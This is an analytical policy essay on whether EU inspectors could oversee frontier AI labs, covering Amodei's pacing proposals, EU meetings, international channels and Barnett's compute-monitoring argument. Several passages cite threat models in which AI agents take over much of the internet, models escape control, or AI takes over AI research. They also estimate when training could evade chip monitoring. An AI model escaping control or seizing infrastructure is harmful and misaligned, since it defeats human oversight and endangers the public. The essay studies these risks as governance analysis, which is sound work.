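Even with such a law, European officials could not enter an office in San Francisco without consent. The EU could instead make inspection a condition of selling in Europe, as it does for medicines. A foreign factory that makes drugs for the European market must meet European manufacturing standards and accept inspections. The EU and the United States now rely on each other's inspections of many of these factories, which saves companies from duplicate inspections. But they first agreed to do so in 1998 and did not begin to apply the agreement fully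 until after they revised it in 2017. Standards for inspecting AI laboratories are much less mature than those for drug factories were in 1998.

### Why a developer might agree or refuse

In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators could publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

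Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

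*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

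The Hungarian plan resembles these proposals and the accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September, but it gives the inspectors more power:

| | Hungary's team | Amodei's evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | EU experts with security clearance | Independent groups such as METR | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Main task | Assess risks during development and testing | Check safety practices, training and models | Check that the company's controls work |
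| Power over a model | Could slow or stop it | Report and publish; a government could block it | None |
| Status | Proposal for the EU | Voluntary at Anthropic; Amodei wants a law | Voluntary |

A developer that already accepts evaluators might agree to European ones for commercial reasons. A legal duty would bind its rivals too, so it would no longer bear the burden of inspection alone. The EU's approval could reassure customers, and access to a market of about 450 million people is worth some inconvenience.

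Trade secrets are a strong reason to refuse joint inspection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the promises of Anthropic and OpenAI but writes that neither company has given its evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. If companies hesitate with evaluators they have agreed to work with, they will probably be more careful with officials from governments trying to build rival models.

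American law might also keep Europeans out. A repeat of the June export order would shut out a French evaluator in California. The White House could also object to Europeans seeing a model before American government testers do, as it did with Britain in September.

Tanács acknowledges a further problem for Hungary. Qubit's *Lehet, hogy jobbat tenne az emberiségnek, ha lassítanánk a szuperintelligenciáért folyó versenyt* (2026) reports that in September, when discussing negotiations with American AI companies for help in using their models, he said foreigners think Russian intelligence moved freely through Hungarian government systems for the previous 16 years. A company with that impression would not want a Hungarian official to have its model weights, and might worry about any team that reports to 27 governments. Requiring evaluators to work only on the company's premises and computers would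 reduce this risk, though they could still remember what they saw.

Developers are most likely to accept a team that can inspect and report if only a public authority can stop a model, and must give reasons for doing so. This would also protect the evaluators' working relationship with the engineers, who might hide doubtful results from evaluators who could immediately halt their project.

### Who should set the pace?

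Some critics of Amodei's essays thought he asked for too little, and others did not want companies to decide. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the head of the company winning the race should not have so much power over the race's rules. Tanács similarly told the Hungarian news agency MTI that voluntary promises are not enough and that governments have to take over such initiatives.

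Amodei partly answers this criticism in his second essay, where he asks for binding law. He also rejects a full pause, because he thinks it is infeasible, wants the benefits of AI, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. thezvi asks him whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he mainly objects to China continuing alone or to stopping at all.

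If only American developers slowed down, they could lose much of their lead. A pause of 60 to 90 days would use up 40% to 60% of a five-month lead over a rival that did not wait. The loss might be smaller, because some rivals learn from the leader's published models and would have less to copy during the pause. But if the wait applied to every new model, an American developer would want some assurance about China before accepting it.

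### What European leaders decided

The EU's heads of government first discussed AI in depth at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, four years after the release of ChatGPT. Finland and Estonia had written to the other countries beforehand to ask for EU measures against serious AI incidents. Calea Europeană reports that the two countries also wanted an independent European ability to evaluate the most advanced models, and investment in building such models. They saw this investment as the basis of Europe's influence over AI. A developer may listen more to a government that understands how to train a frontier model, but learning how to do so would take years.

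The Greek site Infocom reports that the leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral. They discussed subjects including investment, cybersecurity and the protection of children. António Costa, the president of the European Council, suggested that the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

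The leaders then agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times. At the same meeting, they decided who would represent Europe in peace negotiations on Ukraine. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, had told reporters on his way in that there were much more important matters than AI, referring to this decision, the Armenian site Mitk reports. A date for more talks is a modest result, but the meeting was informal and the leaders also had to discuss the war in Ukraine.

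The EU's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay and Anthropic's papers on encryption came out. Tanács said that when the head of one laboratory publishes an essay, governments have to act. Newsbomb reports that France's Anne Le Hénanff rejected the view that AI safety is a matter for other parts of the world. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta wanted a global understanding of dangers such as propaganda and autonomous weapons.

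Poland's Dariusz Standerski instead said legislation was not the solution, and asked for more spending on cybersecurity and an automatic response to attacks. Karsten Wildberger of Germany took the companies' calls for a slowdown seriously but thought Europe was not in a position to decide on one because it was still trying to catch up. The ministers appear to have made no decision on the Hungarian team or on opening negotiations.

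Wildberger's point applies to the pace of development, which Europe has little power to set. It is a weaker argument against a European role in inspection, because Europe has an interest in the safety of AI developed elsewhere, just as a country without a nuclear industry has an interest in the safety of a reactor across the border.

The member states have also been slow to implement existing rules. On 9 November, Mitk reported that 16 of the 27 had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing a national authority under the AI Act. Ten had made a provisional choice, and six had made none. Hungary was one of the six, although it was asking developers to accept a far more demanding form of supervision. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to take legal action against the countries that were late.

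### International channels

An agreement would not have to start from nothing, since governments already discuss advanced AI in several places:

| Channel | EU | United States | China | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International testing network | Member | Member | Not a member | Shared test methods |
| G7 | Takes part | Member | Not a member | Joint positions, voluntary standards |
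| UN panel and dialogue | Through its member states | Member state | Member state | Scientific reports and debate |
| NATO | Most EU countries | Member | Not a member | Shared intelligence, military planning |
| US–China hotline | Not included | Included | Included | Warnings about incidents |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies, including the EU's AI Office and the British institute, which coordinates the network. Its members can run the same test on the same model and work out why their results differ. This is useful for inspection because governments will not accept each other's findings until they trust each other's methods. But the network cannot require anyone to provide a model for testing.

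The G7 can reach political agreement faster because it has few members. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The European Commission wants the G7's working groups to agree on the cyber risks of advanced models, and to cooperate on standards and evaluation. It also invites the other members to help secure open-source software. The German Marshall Fund reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had urged leaders at the June summit in France to go further and form a US-led coalition with binding safety rules, shared terms of access to advanced models, and controls that keep chips from adversaries. China is unlikely to join a coalition designed partly to deny it chips.

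The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI but do not prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue open to all member states. These could give smaller countries a common account of the dangers. However, a meeting of almost 200 governments is poorly suited to discussing how a model could break into a power grid. The Commission devotes one sentence of its action plan to the UN, promising to stay engaged.

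NATO is better suited to sharing secret information about attacks, although four EU countries (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are not members. The Commission plans to strengthen its exchanges with the alliance, including through a forthcoming NATO centre of excellence on AI. NATO's armed forces have an interest in using advanced models themselves, so the alliance may be a better place to share warnings than to negotiate limits on those models.

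Talks between two governments can be even quicker. The Commission wants to use its existing digital and cyber dialogues with partner countries to cooperate on evaluating models and protecting critical infrastructure. It would also encourage regular talks between governments and the leading developers. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, though it would not slow AI development in either country.

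The transatlantic forum proposed by the German Marshall Fund would handle disputes over Washington cutting off its allies' access to a model, which none of these channels is designed to settle. It would build on a promise in the US–EU trade framework to pursue mutual recognition of cybersecurity rules, and on two existing groups, the Trusted Tech Alliance and Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts had asked Washington to lift the June restrictions, so the idea has some support among the people who defend networks. But the United States would have to consult others before using a power it now exercises alone, and the forum would be of little use to Europe without a deadline for hearing complaints.

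### Four roles for the EU

As a regulator, the EU can require developers that want to sell in Europe to answer its questions. Its rules also apply to Chinese companies on the European market, a reach that the American and British testers lack. But the EU's power is weakest before a model goes on sale, which is when Hungary wants the inspectors to start. The US government could also treat a European order to stop a training run as an attack on American industry.

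A second option is to work mainly through the testing network. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) suggests combining the British institute's technical skill with the EU's power to enforce rules. The institute published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. It can pay technical experts double a normal civil service salary, partly because the government counts the cost as research spending. AI Office specialists have contracts that come up for renewal every year and can last six years at most, and longer contracts would be a cheap improvement.

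Developers might stop sending models to the British institute if its findings led to European fines. The institute and the EU's AI Office could share test methods and train each other's staff without causing this problem, while the AI Office collected its own evidence for enforcement.

More European testing could also duplicate British and American work, and another team asking for the same access would take up engineers' time. But the American centre no longer publishes its evaluations, and Europe can't rely on results it isn't allowed to see. Europe would waste the least effort by repeating a few important American or British tests and spending the rest of its time on questions that those testers have not covered.

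The EU could also convene negotiations, as Tanács wants. It is a large market with no leading developer of its own, so it might seem a more neutral host than Washington or Beijing. But it also has little to offer, because it has no frontier model that it could promise to slow down. Its best bargaining asset may be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. However, the Dutch government decides on export licences for those machines, and it may not want to use the licences as leverage in these negotiations.

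American resistance is a more immediate obstacle. Euronews' *„Csak magas IQ-jú emberek jelentkezzenek* (2026) reported in September that President Trump opposed slowing AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms of that month's White House accord as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. But the signatories accepted that the accord's measures could later become law. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

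China's absence from most of these channels is just as serious. Any limit on the pace of development would need both China and the United States, because each would fear that the other was continuing in secret. The EU could start by seeking a smaller commitment that wouldn't require either to slow down, such as a promise to warn other governments within a day of losing control of a model. The American hotline with China suggests that both might accept this. European countries would then hear directly from China or the United States if one of their models escaped.

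Finally, the EU could jointly buy model access for its public bodies and critical industries, an option the Commission is already exploring. This would help organisations this winter, long before a treaty could. But a contract does not guarantee delivery when supplies are short. In early 2021, AstraZeneca delivered far fewer vaccine doses than the EU had expected under its joint contract. Model access would be even less secure, since an export order could end it overnight. Buying access would also make the EU a customer of companies it has to supervise, so the AI Office should stay out of the negotiations.

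The British institute's experience suggests starting with skilled testers, who would be useful in all four roles. They could question a developer's evidence, contribute to the network, advise negotiators on what an agreement can verify, and tell buyers whether a model is worth the price.

### Is time running out?

Some researchers think governments must act soon because they may be unable to later. In early October, more than 20 people, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, published a paper on what could happen if AI takes over AI research. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, retelling The Guardian, reports their warning that years of progress could happen in months, and that the options for action may disappear once this begins. The researchers recommend placing independent auditors inside companies, finding ways to restrain very rapid progress,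 and preparing for it. They also say the consequences are uncertain.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed version of the argument. He considers a system in which governments ban training above a certain amount of computing power, keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and let rivals verify that they are complying. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. Inspectors can therefore feasibly monitor training, but it is nearly impossible for them to monitor the use of a dangerous model after someone has released it.

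Inspection depends on dangerous training remaining large enough to find. Suppose inspectors can reliably detect groups of 1,000 chips or more, and a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today. The computing power needed would have to fall by a factor of 100 before a developer could train the model unnoticed with the same chips and in the same time. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, this would take a little over four years, and at the fastest, a factor of 60, about 13 months. Governments could negotiate a treaty in four years, but probably not in 13 months. There is good evidence that dangerous training will become harder to detect, but how long inspectors will still be able to find it is very uncertain.

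The argument also assumes that lost options are hard to recover. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible. Three of the reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to allow inspections, and weak enforcement. Political will can grow even when fewer technical options remain. In 2023, Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense, and the White House resisted new oversight until the spring of 2026. Barnett himself notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

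The argument for acting early also depends on the early measures not being too burdensome. Reporting requirements and a register of AI chips probably meet that condition, but restrictions on research do not, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need them. A rule written too early may also be based on the wrong measure. For example, ESM3, a protein model that could help with biological weapons, falls below the AI Act's computing threshold.

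Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should be cautious. This makes the argument hard to test, since someone could have used it to demand urgent action in any earlier year. The argument is a good reason to take inexpensive steps that keep options open, but a weaker reason to halt development now.

The EU could soon take one such step with its seven planned AI gigafactories. Mitk reports that it has twice postponed the deadline for bids to build them, most recently to give governments time to complete their budgets. Because public money will pay for part of the project, the EU could require the winning bidders to register every chip and let inspectors verify its location. This would be much easier to arrange before the machines are installed.
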